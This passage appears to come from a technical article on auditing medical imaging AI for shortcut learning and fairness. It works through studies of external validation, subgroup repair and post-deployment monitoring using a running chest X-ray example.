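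Rebalancing and reversing both require the auditor to know which attribute to use, and a performance gap can suggest the wrong one. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Researchers tried balancing the data by sex and altering the parts of the image that differ between the sexes, but neither closed the gap. Later work found that men and women had chest drains and ECG wires in different proportions, and that the model used these to predict disease. When the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

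### Training in Boston and testing elsewhere

Data from another hospital can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) contrasts two kinds of benchmark. In the celebrity photographs, models are tested on a known mismatched group, blond men. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models train on data from three hospitals and are tested on a fourth, where the training hospitals' quirks of staining or sample collection may no longer help. Nobody has to identify those quirks in advance, but the test assumes that they differ at the fourth hospital.

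The largest study of what such a test reveals about fairness comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The number comes from combining:

- four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and recognising X-rays with "No Finding", meaning no abnormality
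- four attributes: age, race, sex, and sex combined with race
- six training methods, including ordinary training, methods that give more weight to some groups, and methods that remove information about the attribute from the model's representation
- 12 settings for each method and three random seeds.

They then tested the models on five other datasets, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. Only the Californian dataset recorded race. They measured fairness by the error that leaves a sick patient untreated. For the three diseases, this is the share of sick patients the model misses. For "No Finding", it is the false-positive rate, because a false positive there means the model declares a sick patient healthy.

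In Boston, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups, but methods for reducing the gaps usually worked. For an enlarged heart, the gap in missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was about 20 points, and some methods closed it while keeping AUC similar. However, for "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

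For every combination of task and attribute, models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC on the external data. The fairness gap in Boston didn't predict the gap elsewhere as consistently. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the two gaps ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five of the 16 and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

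A negative correlation means that the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. A hospital that chose among them by audit results would have done worse than one that chose at random. In half of the combinations, the correlation was 0.5 or higher, so a home audit is often informative, but the home data don't show which half a given model belongs to.

The external hospitals differed from Boston in every way that Yang and colleagues checked, including how common the diseases were and what the images looked like, so their results don't show that shortcuts alone caused the loss of fairness. When they rebalanced a test set so that age, race and disease were unrelated, some of the gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

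### Breaking down a new gap

In one of their examples, a fair model became unfair when it was tested at a different site. They trained the model to recognise "No Finding" on the Californian X-rays and tested it in Boston, the reverse of the main experiment. In California, the false-positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, which was not a significant difference. In Boston, it was 3.2 points higher for women, so the model wrongly declared sick women healthy more often than sick men.

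Yang and colleagues break such a gap into three parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + change for women − change for men

The false-positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and nearly all of the new gap came from the larger increase for women. (The published parts add up to 3.0 rather than 3.2, and rounding could only just explain the difference.) The unequal effect of the move was also a significant part of the gap across the other tasks and attributes examined.

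A hospital can use the breakdown to decide where to look, but the breakdown is only subtraction and doesn't identify a cause. The cause could be a shortcut that worked better for Californian women than for women in Boston, a difference in how the two hospitals label X-rays, or a difference in how ill the women were. The gap may also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set separately for each dataset. A hospital that kept its old threshold could see a different gap.

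The report should also include the change in performance for each group alongside the gap between groups. For instance, when the tag stops predicting the disease, the tag model gets 40 points worse for both sexes, while the gap stays at zero.

### Choosing the model that encodes least

If the home gap is a poor basis for choosing a model, a developer without external data needs another criterion. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules. They first discarded models whose AUC at home was well below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models using only home data, and compared that model's gap on an external dataset with the smallest gap any candidate achieved there. They repeated this for 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

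Two rules for choosing a model did better on average than picking the one with the smallest subgroup gap on data from the training source. Both picked the model whose representation was least useful for predicting the attribute with a probe. Among the training methods, one that removes information about the attribute from the representation gave the smallest gaps on data from other sources.

The p-value for the comparison between the leading rule and choosing the smallest home gap was about 10⁻⁹³, but this overstates the evidence. A p-value that small can't come from 42 results for each rule. It probably comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of those results, and more resampling would shrink it further without adding any data. The 42 results also share models and datasets, so they aren't independent. The leading rule is a reasonable default for developers who have no external data,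 but the finding needs repeating on other models.

This is compatible with the earlier point, which Yang and colleagues also make, that a model may encode an attribute without using it. A model can't use information that its representation doesn't contain, so encoding little about an attribute limits how much harm that attribute can do at a new site. A small performance gap between subgroups at the home site, however, may only mean that the shortcut works equally well for everyone there.

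The evidence also concerns a population of models. Models with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps in Boston, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported cases. As with shortcut testing, this pattern is weak evidence about any one model.

The rule has two practical limits. A linear probe may miss information that the rest of the network can still use. More importantly, the rule covers only the attribute that the developer probes. The tag model does not need to represent a patient's sex, while a sign model that represents the whole X-ray in detail might encode sex strongly. If both passed the AUC cut-off, a hospital that picked the model with less information about sex would pick the tag model.

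### When the new site keeps the shortcut

A model's performance on external data does not always show whether it relies on a shortcut. It may do badly at another hospital without using one, because the scans there are blurrier or the doctors define the disease differently. A model that does use a shortcut may still do well if the shortcut works there too, as a chest drain would at most hospitals.

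The X-ray example shows when this happens. Suppose developers train many models, each of which follows the tag for a randomly chosen share w of patients and the sign for the rest. On the hospital's own data, where 10% of patients are mismatched, their accuracy in percent is 80 + 10w. At a site where m percent are mismatched, it is

80 + (20 − m)w

If 15% of patients at the new site are mismatched, the accuracy there is 80 + 5w. Models that rely more on the tag (higher w) are then more accurate at both sites, so a plot of home accuracy against external accuracy slopes upwards. If 50% are mismatched, the accuracy is 80 − 30w, and the plot slopes downwards. The slope changes direction at 20%, where the tag is as unreliable as the sign, so at any lower percentage, models that rely more on the shortcut score higher on the external test.

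Researchers call the upward slope "accuracy on the line" and have found it in many benchmarks. It fits a well-known result from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared methods meant to cope with new data sources on the same seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Ordinary training, done carefully, was as good as any of these methods. One reading of both results is that shortcuts seldom do much harm in practice.

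Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's correlation with the label changes enough to hurt the model's performance. They derive the conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show accuracy on the line, so by this argument those benchmarks don't test what they are supposed to test.

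The research summarised in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) suggests looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. It advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that are more accurate on the original data distribution are also more accurate on a shifted one. It also advises against averaging results across datasets and against choosing models by tests that differ from the intended use.

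The argument is sound as a warning about what a good external result means, but a benchmark with an upward slope may still be right about the site it came from. If 15% of patients at a hospital are mismatched, the tag model is more accurate there than the sign model, and someone who cared only about that hospital's average this year could reasonably prefer it. However, the tag model misses every sick patient without a tag, and the average doesn't show this.

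### OODSelect

A test set can have an upward slope overall and still contain many cases on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. It doesn't need any recorded attributes. It works as follows:

1. Train a large number of different models on the same data. For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 on four datasets, with designs ranging from early image networks to recent ones.
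2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same sources.
3. Run every model on the external data and record which images each one gets right. The external X-rays were 71,433 images from the Boston collection, and the task was to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality.
4. Choose a number of images, S, and search for the subset of that size on which home accuracy and external accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.
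5. Repeat the search for other values of S. The researchers suggest using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term, whose strength is λ, keeps the total weight close to S. Before calculating the correlation, the method stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in accuracy means more.

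On all 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the images, it was −0.60, so models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on the subset. The study's appendix gives a weaker correlation of −0.46 for the same size, but the discrepancy matters little because the appendix also reports −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000.

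The next table gives the appendix figures for the largest subset reported for each task. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

| External data | Cases | Correlation on all cases | Subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
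| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the rank correlations leave their findings unchanged. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive for the tumour slides from hospital 5 and for the sketches, so a few unusual models may have produced the negative figure there.

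The size of a subset doesn't show how many of its patients the shortcut fails on. Suppose the site where 15% of patients are mismatched has 1,000 patients. Any subset in which more than 20% are mismatched has a negative correlation, so the search could combine all 150 mismatched patients with up to 599 matched ones. The largest such subset would contain about three-quarters of the site's patients, although the tag misleads the models about only 150 of them. Likewise, a shortcut may not fail on all of the 55,000 X-rays.

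### Whether the subset is an artefact

Anyone who searches through 71,433 images for a pattern is likely to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues took this worry seriously and ran several checks:

- **New models.** The search used 60% of the models, another 20% served to choose among search settings, and the reported correlations come from the last 20%.
- **Different designs.** When the models used in the search and those used in the check came from separate families of network, the negative correlation for chest X-rays became weaker but remained.
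- **Random subsets.** On 55,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the correlation was 0.84, about the same as for the whole set.
- **The hardest images.** On the images that most models got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, and it rarely became as negative as on the selected images. The method therefore isn't just collecting difficult cases.
- **Unusual images.** Picking the images least like the training data often gave a positive correlation and never reproduced the negative ones.
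- **Overlap.** Separate searches for subsets of different sizes chose many of the same images.
- **Medical records.** The selected X-rays differed significantly from the whole set in patients' sex and race, in certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, and in the presence of support devices. The share with no abnormality was almost the same, at 39% against 38%.

The check on new models is the most convincing, because a subset that only fitted the quirks of the first group of models wouldn't produce the same result in another. But the researchers held out only models, not images. Their checks show that the pattern is real for these X-rays, but an auditor might not be able to recognise similar patients in a new collection or expect the same failure there.

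Wrong labels are another possible explanation. If an X-ray is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong for it. This would produce a negative correlation in every family of models. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain the largest subset. If models were marked wrong on mislabelled images as often as they were marked right on the others, more than half of the subset's 55,000 images would have to be mislabelled, which is over 38% of the whole collection.

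A difference in labelling rules is harder to exclude. If Boston's doctors counted some minor change as an abnormality and the other hospitals didn't, models that had best learned the other hospitals' rules would do worst on Boston's X-rays. The correlation would then be negative even if the models used no visual shortcut. The association with support devices suggests a familiar kind of shortcut, but the study doesn't test this by changing the devices in the images.

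OODSelect requires too much computing for most hospitals. The chest X-ray models alone took 286 hours on graphics processors. The researchers have published the subsets they found, so developers who use the same benchmarks can report results on them. A hospital with its own data can apply the idea on a smaller scale by comparing its candidate models within each attribute-by-label cell at the new site. If the best model at the original site is the worst in one of those cells, there is a problem that the overall external accuracy doesn't show.

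The researchers also tested vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks. The models' accuracy on the selected images rose with their accuracy on the home data, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. The researchers caution against taking this as robustness, because neither set of images was home data for these models, or both were if their training had included the public datasets.

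### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

A developer who finds that a model relies on the tag will probably try to fix the model, which may then pass a second audit for the wrong reason. Suppose the X-ray sample contains another shortcut. Position matches diagnosis in 85% of patients, with sick patients lying down for the X-ray and healthy patients standing. Position is unrelated to the disease outside this sample, and among patients with the same diagnosis it is unrelated to the tag and the sign.

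The most accurate classifier on the skewed sample now takes a majority vote of tag, position and sign. To repair it, the hospital balances the training data so that the tag no longer predicts the disease. Position is then the most reliable remaining feature, and its log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, outweigh the sign's 1.39. The best classifier on the balanced data therefore flags everyone who is lying down.

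| Result | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst tag-by-diagnosis cell | 68% | 85% |
| Patients whose flag depends on their position | 26% | 100% |
| Accuracy where neither tag nor position predicts the disease | 65% | 50% |

At a hospital where both shortcuts fail, the repaired model does no better than chance and is worse than the original. An audit by tag and diagnosis would still show a large improvement, because accuracy in the worst cell rises by 17 points and all four cells now have the same accuracy.

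Methods designed to combat shortcuts can reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut while increasing its reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were associated with the type of car.

### Repairing the wrong groups

When a model performs worse on one group than another, the usual response is to balance the training data between the groups or give the worse-off group more weight. Alloula and colleagues tested whether this works when a shortcut causes the gap. They trained 306 models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In each training set, a shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of cases in one group and 80% in the other. For the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the groups were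 male and female patients. In the test data, the shortcut, label and group were unrelated to one another.

Without any repair, the models did much worse on the test data, and the gaps were a poor guide to how much worse. For toxic comments, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 72.6%, so the error rate more than doubled. But the gap between comments that mentioned religion and those that didn't shrank from 9.5 points to 0.6, and the gap for mentions of gender, which were the shortcut, shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4. An audit of the new data that looked only at these gaps would have passed the model.

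The researchers then tried different definitions of the groups with two repair methods that change how much each group counts in training. The results are averages over the four datasets and both methods. Accuracy and the gap always refer to the original two groups, such as women and men.

| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
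| The two groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| The two groups, split by label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, label and group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Repair using the two groups themselves, as an audit by sex would suggest, worked no better than repair using random groups. Both scored about one point lower than no repair, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Across all the methods and datasets, repair using the two groups lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments, in one case reducing the AUC by 0.14. Groups based on the shortcut and the label worked much better, even for closing the gap between the original groups.

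Weights can remove a correlation only if they change the share of mismatched cases. The hospital's X-ray sample is half women and half men, and 10% of each are mismatched, so weighting by sex can't change that share. Weighting by tag alone can't either, because 10% of tagged patients and 10% of untagged ones are mismatched. Separating the mismatched patients from the rest requires groups that combine the tag with the diagnosis.

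In Alloula and colleagues' data, balancing the four combinations of shortcut and label makes the shortcut uninformative overall, but it agrees with the label in 73% of cases in one group and 36% in the other. A model that can tell the groups apart could follow the shortcut in the first group and predict the opposite in the second, and be right 67% of the time without using any true feature. Balancing all eight combinations of shortcut, label and group removes this possibility, which is probably why it gave the best results in the table.

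Developers don't need perfect records for such a repair. Performance declined once more than 10% of the shortcut-and-label groups were wrong, but the repaired models still outperformed the unrepaired ones. Dividing the right groups more finely made no significant difference. Alloula and colleagues advise against any repair when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem. For the hospital, that means finding out why there is a gap between women and men before balancing the data by sex, and repeating the tests for other shortcuts after every repair.

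## Auditing after deployment

Once the hospital starts using its X-ray model, it can audit the model's performance on current patients instead of old records. This can catch changes that nobody predicted before release, but only if the hospital learns which patients were actually sick. It may learn this late or only for some patients, and the model's advice may have affected the outcome.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

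Suppose the hospital X-rays 20 patients a day and needs 30 days to confirm a diagnosis. If the tag stops predicting the disease, the hospital will X-ray another 600 patients before it can confirm the first day's diagnoses. About 300 of them will have the disease, and the model will miss 150 of those, compared with 30 before the change.

Some outcomes are never recorded, because this hospital gives a second scan only to flagged patients and sends the rest home. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call the resulting distortion verification bias. The hospital would see the share of flagged patients who are really sick fall from 90% to 50%, but it wouldn't see the sick patients the model had missed. Sensitivity calculated from confirmed cases alone would always be 100%, because every confirmed case was flagged. If the hospital stopped using tags, the model would flag nobody, and the audit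 would have no confirmed diagnoses.

The remedy is to confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of unflagged patients. Before the change, 10% of these patients are sick, and afterwards 50% are. For AI "judges" that check the output of other clinical systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends reviewing samples of the outputs that the judge rejects as well as those it accepts.

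Acting on a model's prediction can also change the outcome, which can make the model look less accurate. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians who see a high predicted risk may schedule a follow-up appointment. Suppose 60 of 100 high-risk patients would have returned without one, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. Only 30 patients return, so 30% of the warnings appear correct instead of 60%.

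Treatment affects audits of diagnostic models less, because it doesn't change whether a patient was sick when the hospital took the X-ray. But a doctor who has seen the model's flag may be more likely to record the disease. Clinicians may also consult a model only for difficult cases, which lowers its accuracy even if the model and the patients haven't changed.

Running the model silently before release avoids some of these problems. The model processes current patients' data, but nobody sees its output, so it can't affect their care. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that requires such a trial before clinicians see any model's results. The trial gives the hospital a baseline, although diagnoses will still be missing for patients whom doctors saw no reason to investigate.

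### How quickly outcomes reveal a failure

A large drop in accuracy is easy to detect once outcomes are available. Suppose the hospital checks confirmed diagnoses in batches of 20 randomly chosen patients and raises an alarm if the model was correct for 13 or fewer. The alarm goes off in 94% of batches if accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%, and in about 0.2% if accuracy is still 90%.

A failure in a small group takes longer to detect. If the change affects only a clinic that sees 5% of the patients, the hospital needs about 400 outcomes overall to get 20 from that clinic. Detecting the failure from overall accuracy with the same error rates would take about 4,600 outcomes, because overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 88%.

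An alarm based on overall accuracy, or on accuracy by sex, can't go off before the shift because neither measure has dropped yet. The audit by tag and diagnosis could already have found the 0% sensitivity in untagged patients. Live monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for that audit, since it detects the failure only after it has harmed patients.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. With one batch a day, a 0.2% false-alarm rate per check gives about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

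One widely used sequential method is the CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence of a problem as each outcome arrives. If c is the lowest acceptable accuracy, and correctᵢ is 1 when the model is right about patient i and 0 otherwise, the chart plots

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − correctᵢ), for patients τ to t

The hospital raises an alarm when C(t) crosses a limit. With c set to 0.85, each correct prediction lowers C(t) by 0.15 and each error raises it by 0.85. The average change per patient is −0.05 at 90% accuracy and +0.35 at 50%. When the tag fails and accuracy falls to 50%, C(t) therefore rises by about 7 over the next 20 patients.

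Taking the maximum over all starting points τ prevents a good early record from hiding a recent failure. An average of all outcomes since release reacts more slowly. If accuracy fell to 50% after 1,000 patients at 90%, it would take another 143 patients for the average to fall to 85%.

### Six ways to monitor one model

Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures for the readmission model, each pairing one of three definitions of failure with one of two data sources. The first two definitions use how often patients return when the model predicts they will, and how often they don't return when it predicts they won't.

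| What the hospital requires | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both shares stay above a minimum on average | Easy to interpret | Can miss a failure in one group |
| Both shares stay above a minimum in each chosen group | Can detect a failure in one of those groups | Needs more data and a correction for multiple tests |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Sensitive to small or local failures | Harder to interpret, and an alarm may reflect a fault that existed at release |

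The data can come from ordinary care, where clinicians decide who gets a follow-up appointment, or from a trial that assigns appointments partly at random. In a trial, the hospital knows each patient's chance of getting an appointment and can correct for it. If a patient had a 20% chance of getting an appointment and got one, their outcome counts five times, because four similar patients probably did not get one.

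With data from ordinary care, the hospital has to estimate these chances in a preliminary study before it can use either of the first two definitions. The correction works only if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. A good model makes this condition less likely to hold, because clinicians who trust it may give an appointment to every high-risk patient and to no one else. The third definition doesn't need these weights. In ordinary care, all three definitions also require records of everything that affects both treatment choice and outcome.

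Feng and colleagues then simulated 12 ways the model could fail after the 500th patient. In each, the true risk rose by 10 or 20 percentage points, either for patients with an appointment or for those without one. The rise affected all of these patients, only those in a group the hospital was monitoring, or only those in a group that partly matched the monitored one. The researchers set each procedure to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

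Among the procedures that corrected for the effect of treatment decisions, checking for overly extreme risks consistently detected the failure best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the failure was small or affected fewer patients. Monitoring averages did better or worse than monitoring groups chosen by the hospital, depending on how widespread the failure was and whether it fell in one of those groups.

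They also tested a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment decisions. It was the fastest to detect a problem when risk rose for everyone, but only partly because of that rise. The share of correct warnings had already dropped when clinicians began following the model. An auditor who tested the procedure only on a failure affecting everyone might have chosen it, even though it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

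Randomising treatment sped up detection when the failure affected patients with follow-up appointments but slowed it when the failure affected those without, because more patients went without appointments under ordinary care. For the third definition, the source of the data made little difference. Feng and colleagues therefore consider checking for overly extreme risks in ordinary care a reasonable choice for this model, although the model may need recalibrating first. The simulations don't show that the same choice would be best for other models.

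The third definition would also suit the X-ray model. Once the tag is unrelated to the disease, the model predicts a 69% risk for patients with a tag but no sign, though only 20% of them are sick. It predicts a 31% risk for patients with the sign but no tag, though 80% of them are sick. Both predictions are off by 49 points, so a few outcomes from these patients would reveal the problem.

### What changes before any outcome arrives

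The hospital could avoid the 30-day wait for outcomes by monitoring how often tags appear, how many patients the model flags, how often the tag and the sign agree, and the model's confidence. Confidence is the predicted probability of the model's diagnosis, so a predicted risk of 31% gives 69% confidence that the patient is healthy.

The table compares these figures at the time of the audit with three later situations. In the first, the tag becomes unrelated to the disease. In the second, a faulty image-processing update makes the sign appear at random in half of all X-rays, while the tag still predicts the disease. In the third, the share of patients with the disease falls to 30%.

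| Measure | At the audit | Tag stops working | Sign stops working | Disease becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a tag | 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Patients flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Tag and sign agree | 74% | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

An alarm based on the number of patients flagged would go off if the disease became rarer, even though the model would still be 90% accurate, but not if the tag stopped working and accuracy fell to 50%.

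The tag and the sign do agree less often when the tag fails. If the hospital raised an alarm whenever they agreed in 60 or fewer of 100 X-rays, it would detect the change 98% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. This alarm needs five times as many patients as the one based on outcomes, but the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. However, someone must have recorded both features, and an auditor who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to compare them.

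Average confidence also falls, so it could serve as an alarm here. But at 83%, it greatly overestimates accuracy, because the model is right only half the time. If a model ignored the sign completely, its average confidence would stay at 90% and give no warning.

Better software can't fully solve this problem, because the X-rays show the same pattern whether the tag or the sign stops working. In both cases, each of the four combinations of tag and sign appears in 25% of X-rays, but the model is 50% accurate in one case and 90% accurate in the other. The hospital can tell which has happened only by confirming some diagnoses.

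### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy on new data from a model's confidence or other properties of its output. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

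Nine of the ten methods were effective on small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. The methods did much worse on three datasets with strong spurious correlations. One method was effective on the birds, none on the celebrity photographs and one on a collection of chest X-rays. In many cases, the methods tended to rank worse models above better ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. Models that had learned to associate blond hair with women often classified blond men as not blond, and did so with high confidence. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy would give a failing model a good score.

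Part of the result may come from the test design. For these three datasets, the test data contained only the worst group, such as blond men, so every case had the same correct label. Some methods compare the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the original data. If everyone in the test is blond, a more accurate model predicts "blond" more often, moves further from the original mix and gets a worse score, even without a shortcut.

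Yu and colleagues checked whether testing a single category was the problem. They applied five methods that don't depend on the mix of labels to separate categories of another image collection, which had no strong spurious correlation. The five methods' average correlation for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79, compared with 0.29 for the birds, 0.28 for the celebrities and −0.50 for the chest X-rays. Testing a single category therefore can't explain the whole failure, and a shortcut is a likely reason for the rest. But the benchmark measures how well a method ranks many models, while a hospital usually needs to know how accurate its one model is.

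A drop in confidence can still be a useful warning. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) proposes an index that compares a model's confidence on new images with its confidence on reference images, and treats a drop as possible evidence of worse performance. The index would work for the X-ray model that uses both the tag and the sign. But steady confidence isn't evidence that a model is still accurate, as the model that ignores the sign shows.

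### Detecting unusual images and changed populations

Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs unlike the training data so that a person can check them. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Ming, Yin and Li tested whether spurious correlations make this detection less reliable. They trained bird classifiers on data where the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of images. They then showed the classifiers pictures without birds, with the detector set to accept 95% of normal bird pictures.

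| Pictures without birds | Wrongly accepted at 50% | Wrongly accepted at 70% | Wrongly accepted at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land and water scenes | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| House numbers | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| Other scenes, first collection | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Other scenes, second collection | 23% | 43% | 53% |

Each figure is an average of only four training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. The trend is still fairly convincing because it was similar across different kinds of picture. On average, the classifiers labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, so the background alone was often enough to determine the prediction.

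A detector that examined the classifier's internal representation was much better at rejecting unrelated pictures than one based on the classifier's confidence. When the background matched in 70% of training images, it accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated pictures, while the confidence-based detector accepted 48%. But it still accepted 69% of the empty land and water scenes, compared with 75% for the confidence-based detector.

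Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the change in the X-ray example. An X-ray of a sick patient without a tag isn't unusual, because the training data contained 50 of them. The change is in how common such patients are, which is visible only across many X-rays.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) presents tests for changes in the mix of patient subgroups. The best method trains a second network to tell images in the original validation data from images the hospital has collected since. If this network can separate images it wasn't trained on better than chance, the population has probably changed. A permutation test shuffles images between the two sources many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. The method doesn't require diagnoses or group labels.

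The method was tested on retinal photographs by replacing images from the original mix of patients with images from a single group. The table shows how often it detected the change at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| New images come only from | 30 images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other recorded illnesses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | 73% | 100% | 100% |
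| One ethnic group (average) | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Women | 28% | 78% | 98% |

A simpler test that compared only the diagnostic model's outputs failed completely to detect the change to images of women, which supports checking the images as well as the predictions. The small sample sizes in the table exclude the images needed to train the second network. The researchers had 78,126 training images, but when they used only 1% of them, the method still detected the change in image quality 72% of the time with 100 test images.

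Most of these changes were extreme, since real hospitals rarely lose every patient outside one group. The researchers also tested milder changes in image quality and could reliably detect a fivefold over-representation of low-quality images. But they didn't test a change in the correlation between attributes that leaves the proportions of each attribute the same. In the X-ray example, the best possible network would use how often the tag and the sign agree, and would separate old from new X-rays only 62% of the time.

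A detected change may also be harmless. In Koch and colleagues' data, the model that graded eye disease was 87.9% accurate for women and 86.8% overall, so the change to female patients would have slightly raised its average accuracy. The useful response to such an alarm is to confirm diagnoses for some current patients. Grouping unlabelled cases by appearance and prediction, as Domino can do, may help auditors decide which patients to check first.

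### Making better use of a few diagnoses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans that they didn't report. Even so, the figure suggests that outsiders can seldom check how a device will be monitored.

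Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests with known error rates. They propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a drop in performance larger than a stated tolerance, and finally to identify the groups most affected. They also recommend methods that need few confirmed outcomes, because expert review is slow and expensive.

If the hospital tested performance only after detecting a change in age, sex or the share of patients flagged, it would miss the shortcut's failure, which changes none of these. Regular checks of confirmed diagnoses should therefore continue even when the other tests detect no change. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test for changes in where errors occur, which can detect a failure in one group while overall accuracy stays the same.

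A hospital can audit with fewer diagnoses by checking the patients for whom the model's confidence is lowest. For the X-ray model, these include unflagged patients who have the sign. Before the tag fails, 31% of them are sick, and afterwards 80% are. If the hospital checks 20 of these patients and raises an alarm when 13 or more are sick, it will detect the change 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. But this would miss confident errors, like those models made on blond men, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample.

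Prediction-powered inference combines a few confirmed outcomes with many estimated ones. Suppose a second model, using later medical records, estimates that the X-ray model was wrong about 12% of 5,000 patients. The hospital confirms the diagnosis for 200 of those patients, chosen at random, and finds that the X-ray model's error rate among them is six percentage points higher than the second model estimated for the same 200. Adding those six points to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18% for all 5,000.

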